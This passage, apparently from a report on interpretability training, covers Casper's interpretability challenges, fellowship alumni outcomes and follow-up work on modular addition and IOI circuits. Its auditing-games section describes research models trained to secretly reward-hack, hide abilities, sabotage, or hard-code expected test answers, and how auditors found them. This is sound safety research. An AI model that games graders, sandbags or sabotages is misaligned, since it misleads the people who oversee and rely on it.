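4. If $y < 133 - x$ and the total is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. The label is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

For the pair (30, 20), step 1 adds nothing because 900 is more than $200\sqrt{20}$, which is about 894. Step 2 subtracts 2. In step 3, $30^{1.5}$ is about 164.3, and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, so the step subtracts 1. The total is −3, which is not low enough for step 4, so the label is 0. For (30, 21), 900 is less than $200\sqrt{21}$, which is about 917, so step 1 adds 3. This brings the total to 0 and changes the label to 1.

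Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried the usual tools, including attention patterns, patching and removing neurons, but these did not explain the network. They made progress after they fixed every attention head at its average pattern and found that the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs. Most of the computation therefore did not depend on how the attention patterns varied between pairs. They then found two directions in the residual stream, just after the attention layer, that carried nearly all the relevant information. A pair got the label 1 only if it passed a threshold in both directions, and the MLP did little more than combine the two conditions. This description matched the full network on 97.4% of pairs, and about 94% of its labels stayed the same under causal scrubbing.

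But each direction was only a lookup table. The network had stored a number for every possible value of $x$ and another for every value of $y$, and it added the two. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no square roots or remainders, and concluded that the network had largely memorised the shapes in its training data and filled in the gaps from neighbouring points. If so, nobody could read Casper's rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

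Casper had asked for the rule, so he could have rejected this solution. He declared the challenge solved, with a caveat, because he found the argument thorough and saw little room for improvement. He still wanted to know why the network made its mistakes near the curved boundaries between labels rather than near the stripes that step 3 produces.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found a rule for the digit classifier, but their conclusion that the other network had no formula in its weights may be better evidence of transfer. That network looked so much like the modular addition network that someone who had learned from the latter would expect a formula. They gave reasons for abandoning that expectation.

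Casper took the transformer as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs. He also warned that a person may understand a model very well without learning anything useful about the subject it was trained on. One network is weak evidence for such broad conclusions. His rule was a patchwork of arbitrary conditions, and memorising most of it may have been the easiest way to score 97%.

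### A rival explanation

Some months later, another researcher argued in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* that the transformer does contain a coherent algorithm. The researcher laid out all the pairs in a grid, with one row for each value of $x$. Every row follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, a single switch in either direction, or two switches in either order. Row 30, for example, switches from 0 to 1 between $y$ = 20 and $y$ = 21. The researcher claims that the network learned each row's pattern and roughly where the switches fall.

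As evidence, the author kept four of the 1,024 MLP neurons and removed the rest of that layer's contribution. One neuron pushes certain entire rows towards 1, and each of the others pushes the left or right part of a row towards one label. Together the four reproduced 98.7% of the network's labels. The author also found that attention was useful, though Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected it to be mostly noise. Freezing all eight heads left 92.9% of the labels unchanged, while freezing all but two particular heads left 98.9% unchanged. Those two heads seem to carry a blurred copy of $y$ forward.

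The two accounts can be partly reconciled. In a later comment, the author suggested that the network might have learned the row patterns as an algorithm and filled in the switching points by interpolation. But the accounts still disagree about what matters in the network, and because both predict its labels very well, predictive accuracy can't distinguish them. The faithfulness test for the IOI circuit was no better at distinguishing explanations.

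Casper could not settle the matter either. He knew the rule he had used for training but not the mechanism the network had learned, so he could check whether a proposed rule was right but could judge a proposed mechanism only by how convincing it was. He found the new analysis compelling too, and offered a further $500 to charity. Its author was less sure. The author had set a second transformer's weights by hand so that it followed the rule by a similar method, but accepted that this showed only that such a mechanism was possible. The author also pointed out that if the row account is right and the earlier one is wrong, a wrong explanation had passed causal scrubbing.

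### Who solved them, and who got stuck

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described themselves as somewhat experienced researchers, and they needed about 24 working hours for each network, plus a couple of days of further tests by Heimersheim. Casper reports that several other people who contacted him had tried one or both challenges and got stuck. He does not say how many or what training they had. With one successful pair and an unknown number of failures, it is impossible to calculate a success rate for people who began with starter projects.

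The reanalysis came from someone who seems more like the newcomers in question. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* was the author's first technical post on the forum where it appeared. It took about a month of focused work on a three-month grant, after roughly a month of trying out ideas in the field. An earlier attempt on the same network had lasted a few days and made no progress. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and the extra month spent on a single small network may explain it better than any earlier exercise does.

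It is also unclear whether the solvers needed circuit training. Principal component analysis was decisive for both networks, and any statistician knows it. More specialised habits, such as thinking in terms of the residual stream and distrusting crude deletions, clearly helped with the explanation. But good machine learning engineers who had never traced a circuit might have done just as well, and nobody gave the networks to such a group for comparison.

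Casper called his own challenges "completely toy" and said that future ones should not be. One commenter disagreed, writing that toy problems are open to more people, take few resources to repeat, and isolate one difficulty at a time. The commenter added that they give immature methods a place to develop, and that researchers can drop whatever fails on larger models. Casper replied by pointing to his earlier argument that toy problems had helped make the field unproductive. That exchange was about developing methods. For testing people, a small network with a secret rule has the advantage that their explanations can be checked against a known answer, which a large language model lacks. The task also has some basis in real work. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a public puzzle in which the trading firm released all of a network's weights and left solvers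 to discover its function, as its own researchers sometimes have to do.

Casper went on to a bigger project, a contest to help ordinary online workers spot trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model) in full-sized image classifiers (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). With the best method in the earlier benchmark, workers had picked the right trigger out of eight options 49% of the time. The contest entries set a new record, but helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult. The contest scored each method's pictures, so its results are weak evidence of the entrants' skill.

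### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group has to find it without being told what it is. The models are usually full-sized language models, so the games avoid the complaint about toy models, and the first group still knows the correct answer.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a prominent game of this kind with human teams in 2025. They had trained a language model to secretly pursue reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from whatever grades it instead of doing what the grader was meant to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden objective. That is a good result on a much more realistic problem than Casper's. But four teams are far too few to separate the effect of interpretability training from that of general ability, and a team can't play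 the same game again once it knows the answer.

To get round this, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to winning, though the search requires no knowledge of circuits. Agents often failed by fixating on an early hypothesis, which Nanda also warns human beginners about. These win rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop it.

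Later comparisons have been less favourable to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one that had another AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with more robust training against confessing. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, also found that interpretability methods helped an AI auditor but that the best black-box methods helped it more.

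Some of the failures in *AuditBench* had little to do with the tools. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator, itself an AI model, an excellent clue by picking out dictionary entries about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to come up with the right one. Replicating a known result mainly gives practice at checking. However, a human with some experience might have made better use of the clue than this investigator did.

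AI agents now play most of these games, so the newer results mainly compare tools and provide little evidence about how to train people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that even the results for tools can vary greatly with how the flaw was trained in, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

Auditing games with human investigators have had mixed results since 2025. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a team of investigators could not reliably tell models that were hiding their abilities from harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one auditor, Samuel Bowman, correctly sorted three saboteurs from two benign models within two hours. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and Bowman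 does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. An AI agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman caught the other two by reading the conversations that had scored highest for worrying behaviour.

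## What became of the people who passed through the training programmes?

Too few people have tried problems with hidden answers for their results to show how well a way of training works. Far more people have gone through training programmes, and some programmes later asked them what they were doing. MATS has the longest record, but its figures combine interpretability with every other kind of AI safety research and don't separate people who began with a replication from those who didn't.

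### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these groups make up 78% of respondents, but someone doing research "independently" could have a grant and regular collaborators or be between jobs.

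A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. The share in alignment work would be 36% if all 85 had left the field and 90% if all had stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so 78% is probably too high for alumni as a whole.

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can publish without peer review. Others had written conference and journal papers. MATS also reports that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes everyone who thought this only possible, so the claim is weaker than it looks. Only 8% said MATS had made their work much better.

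Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how it had helped with these applications, 49% credited better research or technical skills, 38% credited credentials that an employer could recognise, and 8% said it had made no difference.

That is some support for the view that MATS taught people something, but they may have learned it from each other. Among alumni, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

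Participants in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme thought they had improved, on average, by 1.93 points on a ten-point scale in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill, and 1.35 in research taste, according to MATS's retrospective. Mentors assessed 56 of the participants and judged that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team.

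After that programme, 36 people stayed on for a four-month extension, and MATS heard back from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job. MATS attributed unemployment among its alumni partly to gaps in skills and experience and partly to there being too few safety jobs for the people who wanted them. Most participants in the extension had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

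### Later figures

In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety. By October 2026, MATS was reporting on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The second figure also includes more recent graduates, so the difference does not necessarily mean that people are leaving the field. MATS does not say how many alumni it traced or what counts as working in the field.

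*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles from MATS and eight other fellowships, also found a figure of about 80%. Its author looked people up instead of surveying them, which reduces the problem of missing replies. But the author judged by eye who was working in AI safety, with help from AI tools, and warned that the result was only a rough guide.

The most detailed later data come from an unsigned MATS selection analysis dated 10 May 2026. It was probably internal work, because it uses application records and mentors' ratings that MATS would hold, and it recommends changes to the next intake. Some of its written conclusions don't match its tables.

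In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, the benefit alumni named most often was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The survey had 123 respondents, of whom 106 could be matched to application data. According to the analysis's written summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. That is true only if the last three answers are added together, and because people could give more than one answer, the total may count some of them more than once. Skills also came ahead of credentials in the 2024 survey, so neither survey supports the claim that alumni valued MATS mainly for its name.

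The survey's employment figures look wrong. For one group of 18 people, the table lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. The publication figures are more believable. Across all groups, 68 of the 106 respondents reported a publication after MATS, and 35 reported a paper at a top conference. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper limit.

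MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a publication tracker instead. For programmes 5 to 8, it found at least one publication for 69 of the 116 people who stopped after the main programme (59%) and 134 of the 179 who went on to an extension (75%). People who took an extension had more time to finish a paper and had also passed another round of selection. In 2024, for instance, extension applicants needed funding, a good research plan and their mentor's endorsement. In the two most recent groups analysed, having published before applying was one of the best predictors of publishing after the programme.

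### Nanda's stream

In MATS, each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda. Nanda's stream is the most relevant to starter projects, and it is both a training course and a long selection process.

For the round that opened in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned. About 32 people then entered a paid five-week exploration phase online. They prepared part-time for three weeks, which could include reading papers and doing research projects of a few days each, then spent two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Based largely on these sprints, Nanda chose about eight people for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. They worked on papers in pairs, and each pair met him for 90 minutes a week. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications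 Open!* (2025), a mailing-list announcement, describes the same five-week phase for about 32 people in the next round.

The short projects in the preparation weeks resemble the throwaway projects that Nanda recommends to beginners. But participants have already impressed him with a small piece of research before they start these projects. He then keeps about a quarter of the group. If the final eight do well, the selection process may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

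In 2025 Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS, and that 15 of his papers with junior researchers had reached top conferences. Seven of the people he had mentored were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, repeats the figures of 50 researchers and seven at major AI companies. These are Nanda's own counts, and he does not say what became of the other 41 or so, many of whom may have good jobs elsewhere.

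Some of the best-known alumni were not beginners. Nanda says that Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had each written several strong interpretability papers before they joined his stream. Conmy co-wrote the IOI paper, so he had helped discover the circuit that other newcomers replicated. He now leads an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reports to Nanda. Engels was doing a PhD in interpretability when Nanda persuaded him to leave and join his team. Nanda, whose training is in question, made both hiring decisions.

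The better evidence for training comes from an earlier round, in which five of the eight people chosen had little experience of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda says they did very well. However, they may have had plenty of research experience in other fields, and they had all passed the same demanding selection process.

The people who left after the exploration phase could be more informative, because they had the short projects and the sprint but not the 12 weeks of close supervision. In that round, five of them found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Nanda has not reported how these people were doing a year or two later.

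MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* traced 23 of his trainees through the main application process for summer 2026. MATS's central scoring system rejected 14 of them, but mentors ranked eight of those 14 as people they would like to work with. In all, mentors ranked 13 of the 23 trainees (57%), compared with 147 of the 791 applicants (19%) who reached the final stage of the empirical research track.

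This could mean that the training had made people better than their applications suggested. But Nanda ran his own selection process alongside the central one, and some of the rankings may have been his, in which case the result would partly reflect his good opinion of people he had already chosen and trained. The analysis does not include the number of trainees other mentors ranked, which would settle the question.

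The central score is not a reliable measure of research ability either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave participants in three successive programmes. The analysis also found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

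### ARENA, REMIX and the hackathons

ARENA, a London course in the engineering skills used in AI safety, comes closer to measuring what people gain from replication, because it asks participants to rate themselves out of ten before and after the course. The course lasts four or five weeks, one of which covers transformers and mechanistic interpretability. That week, participants replicate results from key papers, and the syllabus includes the IOI task.

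| Course | People | Mechanistic interpretability | Finding circuits | Reinforcement learning | Evaluating language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | Not available | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 4.3 to 7.9 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Participants gained much more confidence in finding circuits, the task they had just practised, than in interpretability as a whole. This would fit with replication teaching a fairly narrow skill, but their confidence rose by similar amounts in the other subjects, so a good week of teaching may have this effect whatever the topic. Higher confidence also doesn't show that participants became more competent. In the 2026 course, average confidence in finding circuits rose by 3.6 points even though some participants said they and others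 had got through only about half of the interpretability material.

The job figures are even weaker evidence of the training's effect. At the end of the 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes as a direct result of attending. In 2025, eight of 28 had offers, most of which also predated the course. Every participant takes the interpretability week, so ARENA has no comparison group that skipped it.

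A course solely on interpretability would be a better test. Redwood Research's REMIX residency brought newcomers to Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 to study small language models, and the AI safety organisation Apart Research has run weekend interpretability hackathons. Neither organisation seems to have published a follow-up on what its interpretability participants did next. The analysis of 600 profiles includes 52 people from Apart's longer fellowship, nine of whom later did another fellowship, but it does not separate them by research topic.

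That analysis also shows why it is hard to credit any one programme. Of the 218 MATS alumni it covers, 33 had already done another fellowship, and seven people had done both MATS and ARENA. If someone who did two programmes gets a job, both can count it as a success.

### Joseph Bloom, and some people who left

Joseph Bloom's career is an encouraging example of this route into the field. He studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, then moved into AI safety with independent funding. At that stage he described himself as a research engineer working on interpretability in reinforcement learning, and as one of two people maintaining TransformerLens, the software library Nanda had built. He researched decision transformers, which predict sequences of actions instead of words. Nanda's list included a reinforcement learning category, but it isn't clear whether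 Bloom began with a listed problem.

Joseph Bloom joined Nanda's stream for the winter 2023–24 programme. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with sparse autoencoders, and now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. The team worked on the auditing game with models that hid their abilities. According to his own forum profile, also titled *Joseph Bloom*, he co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research. ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists eight publications, including a 2025 conference paper on a flaw in how sparse autoencoders divide up concepts.

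His experience with TransformerLens probably helped him write SAE Lens, since both give researchers access to a model's activations. This is a plausible example of transfer, but the skill was building research software, so it is weak evidence about whether repeating a known circuit would have helped. He also had funding and a research project before he joined Nanda's stream.

In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom recommends the programme for learning quickly and building a network. But in a 2023 interview with his brother, *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, he said he suspected that people entering alignment through programmes such as MATS and ARENA were often doing too much theory or too much empirical work.

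Bloom and Conmy are easy to trace because they succeeded and because MATS or Nanda uses them as examples when recruiting. Students who replicated a circuit, found nothing new and left the field are rarely profiled. A few comments in the 2024 MATS survey come from people who went elsewhere or struggled. One was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and was beginning to doubt they could make a difference. A third said MATS had made them feel they did not belong in the AI safety community, and had reduced their involvement.

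MATS also identified three early alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third helped start-ups at an investment programme. It is unclear from these comments whether each person had trained in interpretability, so the comments can't show how many people tried a starter project and left.

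### What comparison would isolate the effect of replication

These career outcomes could look much the same even if replicating circuits taught people nothing. Nanda selects people who can already do a small research project well. He helps them choose a question and decide when to abandon it, which he describes as lending them his research taste while they develop their own. A good paper from one of his pairs is therefore partly his work. In the 2024 MATS survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme, and a collaborator can lead to a paper or a job whatever their first project was.

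The field has also grown. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows and about 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. New organisations create jobs for other alumni, which would help keep the share of alumni working in AI safety high regardless of how they trained. But competition has grown too. Applications to ARENA rose from about 350 for its spring 2025 course to 571 for the equivalent course a year later. Someone who replicated a circuit in 2022 may have done well partly because few other people could do it then.

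MATS could learn more about its effect by following the people it almost accepted. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied, about 120 received offers and about 63 were on the waiting list. A lottery among applicants of similar quality would be a fairer test than comparing those two groups, because mentors had ranked the people with offers higher. According to the selection analysis, fine distinctions among the strongest applicants are largely guesswork, so MATS would lose little by choosing some of them at random.

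But a lottery for places would test the combined effect of everything MATS provides, including the mentors, the stipend and the other participants. To isolate the effect of replication, a programme would have to randomly assign similar people to replications or small original projects, which the Amsterdam course did not do. Nanda's exploration phase would suit this experiment, because his 32 participants already spend three weeks preparing and then do a research sprint. Researchers who did not know which group each person came from would judge the sprints, and someone would follow all 32 for a couple of years, including those who left the field.

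One round would have too few participants. If half of one group eventually published a peer-reviewed paper, compared with 70% of the other, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting both groups would take six rounds of 32 people, or about three years at two rounds a year. The judges might detect a difference sooner if they scored each person's work on a scale, but participants would have to do the scored work alone, since a score for a pair would not show what either person had learned.

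## How much of the follow-up work was new?

Starter projects could have trained people well and still produced many papers from which researchers learned very little. Critics say the field reached saturation, the point at which another study of the same kind adds little to what is known. Whether they are right depends on the kind of follow-up. Some papers reproduce an earlier result, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* did for the linear probes on Othello. Some apply a published method to a new task, for instance by tracing how GPT-2 Small picks a pronoun instead of a name. Others correct the original result, and a few introduce a new method or describe something nobody had noticed.

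The complaint about saturation applies mainly to papers that repeat known results or study new tasks. Researchers will probably learn less from the thirtieth circuit found by the same method than they did from the third, but a correction is useful however many papers came before it. Nanda again helped produce the evidence, since he co-wrote several of the follow-ups, including some of the corrections.

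### What the trackers list

Trackers for Nanda's list give a partial count of what people finished. People could submit completed work to Bailey's tracker, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, to be listed beside the problem it addressed. The first 98 entries cover toy language models, circuits in real language models, algorithmic problems, and a few problems on how networks pack several concepts into the same neurons. Eighteen of these entries clearly list existing work.

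| Difficulty rating | Problems | Problems with existing work listed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7, plus 2 unclear |
| A–B or A–C | 5 | 0 |
| B | 46 | 8 |
| B–C or harder | 34 | 3 |

More than half of the A-rated problems have work listed, compared with 11 of the other 85. Of the two unclear entries, one links to code that may be unfinished, and in the other someone has typed links over the problem. Eight more entries have only the name of someone who planned to work on them, and about 70 have nothing listed. So people favoured the easiest exercises, but there is little sign that they exhausted the list.

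The tracker relies on people reporting their own work, and its latest dated entry is from May 2025. A second tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers all 339 problems, 64 of them rated A. It has no dated note after April 2024. Some of the listed work is slight or appears twice. One contributor describes a course project as only a partial solution, and the same explanation of how a transformer does addition is listed under two problems.

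More seriously, Bailey's tracker omits some of the best-known papers. Only two of the 11 entries for extending the IOI paper list any work. The entry on what Negative Name Mover Heads do outside the IOI task is blank, as is the entry on whether backup heads follow a general pattern, although researchers published work on both questions in 2023 and 2024. The tracker may record beginners' notebooks better than published research, which would exaggerate the preference for easy problems.

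Some of the easy problems also led to new research. One A-rated problem is to work out how a network finds the larger of two whole numbers. The tracker links this family of problems to Jason Gross's code for checking an explanation in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In 2024 Gross and colleagues proved guarantees about the accuracy of small networks that find the largest number in a list, using explanations of how the networks work. This was a new use for interpretability on a beginner's exercise. The entry for a B-rated problem, on continuing sequences such as the days of the week, lists a post about how GPT-2 Small handles time and a later paper on attention heads that output the next item in a sequence.

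### Modular addition

The follow-ups to the modular addition study mostly tested whether other networks use the same method. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the task from addition to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The turns of a dial with 113 positions form one group, and combining two turns is the same as adding modulo 113. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another, in which the order of two shuffles matters.

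Chughtai and his co-authors proposed one algorithm for all such tasks:

1. Represent the two inputs $a$ and $b$ as matrices, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply the matrices to get $\rho(ab)$, which represents the combined operation.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, multiply by the matrix that undoes $c$ and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is largest when $c$ is correct.

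For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the score that Nanda and colleagues had found in their network. Their method based on trigonometric identities is therefore a special case of the more general method based on matrices and traces.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores of the network they trained on card shuffles. One set consists of single numbers, 1 for a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other consists of four-by-four matrices, and the trace of each is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. Undoing a correct candidate returns all five cards to their places, so the trace is 4, while undoing a candidate that is wrong by one swap returns only three, so the trace is 2.

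"A Toy Model of Universality" tested whether networks that learn similar tasks arrive at similar solutions, a hypothesis called universality. The networks all learned the same general algorithm, but they differed in which sets of matrices they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. The paper concluded that studying one network isn't enough to understand the others. Its introduction had said that if universality was false, researchers should turn to more automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. The mixed result was therefore partly an argument for moving from toy models to those methods.

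Dashiell Stander and colleagues soon challenged the claim about a common algorithm. They studied networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by Gavin McCracken and colleagues. In Stander's account, the networks use cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related operations. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card to third place form one coset. A network can identify the correct shuffle by computing enough of the cosets that contain it.

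For the four-by-four matrices, the two mechanisms can give the same output scores. A network can count how many cards the answer and a candidate put in the same place by checking one card at a time, and each check tests whether both shuffles belong to the same coset. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to tell the mechanisms apart. A student who only reproduced the close fit to the output scores would have had no reason to doubt the first explanation.

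Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in "The Clock and the Pizza", found that even modular addition has more than one solution. They called the original mechanism a clock because it adds the angles of the two inputs. In the other mechanism, which they called a pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again standing for the two angles, the average is

$$\left(\tfrac{\cos\alpha+\cos\beta}{2},\ \tfrac{\sin\alpha+\sin\beta}{2}\right) = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

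On a clock face, the average of the points for 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that gives 6. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Using several frequencies avoids this problem, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Depending on the training settings, a network could learn either mechanism, and some networks learned both at once.

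McCracken and colleagues argue that these mechanisms are versions of a single, more abstract method. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 times 13, whereas 113 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. But a network can get a similar effect from groups of numbers that sit close together on a circle, which they call approximate cosets.

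In the earlier example, the correct answer was 17. On the circle for frequency 14, the numbers nearest to 17 are 1, 9, 25 and 33. On the circle for frequency 35, they are 46, 59, 88 and 101. If one group of neurons narrows the answer to 17 and its neighbours on the first circle, and another group does the same on the second, only 17 fits both. Real neurons respond to wider ranges of numbers, and more strongly to some than others, so a network needs more than two frequencies to separate the right answer clearly.

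Their theory also predicts roughly how many. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for addition modulo $n$, so that the highest possible score is $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of that maximum if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For $n$ = 113, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of success and a lead of 10%. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

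Earlier theoretical work had described one-layer networks that use every available frequency (56 for modulus 113). McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a second hidden layer or a trainable table of input vectors learned far fewer. In clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks, the number of frequencies then grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken's team tested networks of up to four layers on both prime and composite moduli, whereas past work had concentrated on prime moduli and representative networks from a few training runs.

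How far this settles the dispute depends on what someone wants to explain. The theory predicts how many frequencies a network will learn, which neither the clock nor the pizza account could do alone. But it does so by leaving out the details that distinguish the two accounts. A researcher who wants to know how a particular network's weights combine 50 and 80 still has to find out whether the network contains a clock, a pizza or both.

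None of these four papers simply repeated the original result. Three came from teams that did not include Nanda, and they changed the accepted answer to a problem that many people would have considered solved. This counts against the claim that the whole area was saturated. Still, the four papers took a lot of skilled effort, and most of their findings concern a family of small mathematical tasks.

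### Indirect object identification

Many newcomers applied the IOI paper's methods to other tasks. For example, Bailey's tracker includes a hackathon project on a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small. The more influential follow-ups returned to the original circuit, either to automate the method Wang and colleagues used to find it or to explain parts they had left unexplained.

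Conmy led the best-known attempt at automation in 2023. His team's program starts with every connection in the network and works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. To check the remaining circuits, the team compared them with circuits already traced by hand, including IOI. For a task about completing a range of years, the program kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had previously found. The method was new, but the team could test it only because others had done the slow manual work first.

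Callum McDougall, Conmy, Nanda and others studied one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues had found these heads but had not explained why a model would have them. McDougall's team concluded in 2023 that this one suppresses copying. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. This makes the right answer less likely in IOI, but elsewhere it can stop the model from repeating itself. The team estimated that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect across ordinary text.

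The backup heads led to research on self-repair, in which a network partly makes up for the loss of a component. Cody Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that self-repair occurs in several families of language models but is incomplete and noisy. Part of it happens without a second head taking over, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final output. Removing a head can shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including the output of other components that push towards the same answer.

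Work on the IOI task also led to a correction to the field's methods. Researchers had begun to patch single directions within an activation instead of the whole activation, hoping to find exactly where a model stores a piece of information. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can change the output even when the model does not normally use that direction.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first records which name came first, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is always 0 on normal prompts. The activation is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one. If a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the clean run into the corrupted run, the activation becomes (0, 1). The later layers now receive a 1 that neither prompt would produce, and the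 output changes. She might conclude that she has found where the model stores the order of the names, when her patch has actually switched on a dormant pathway.

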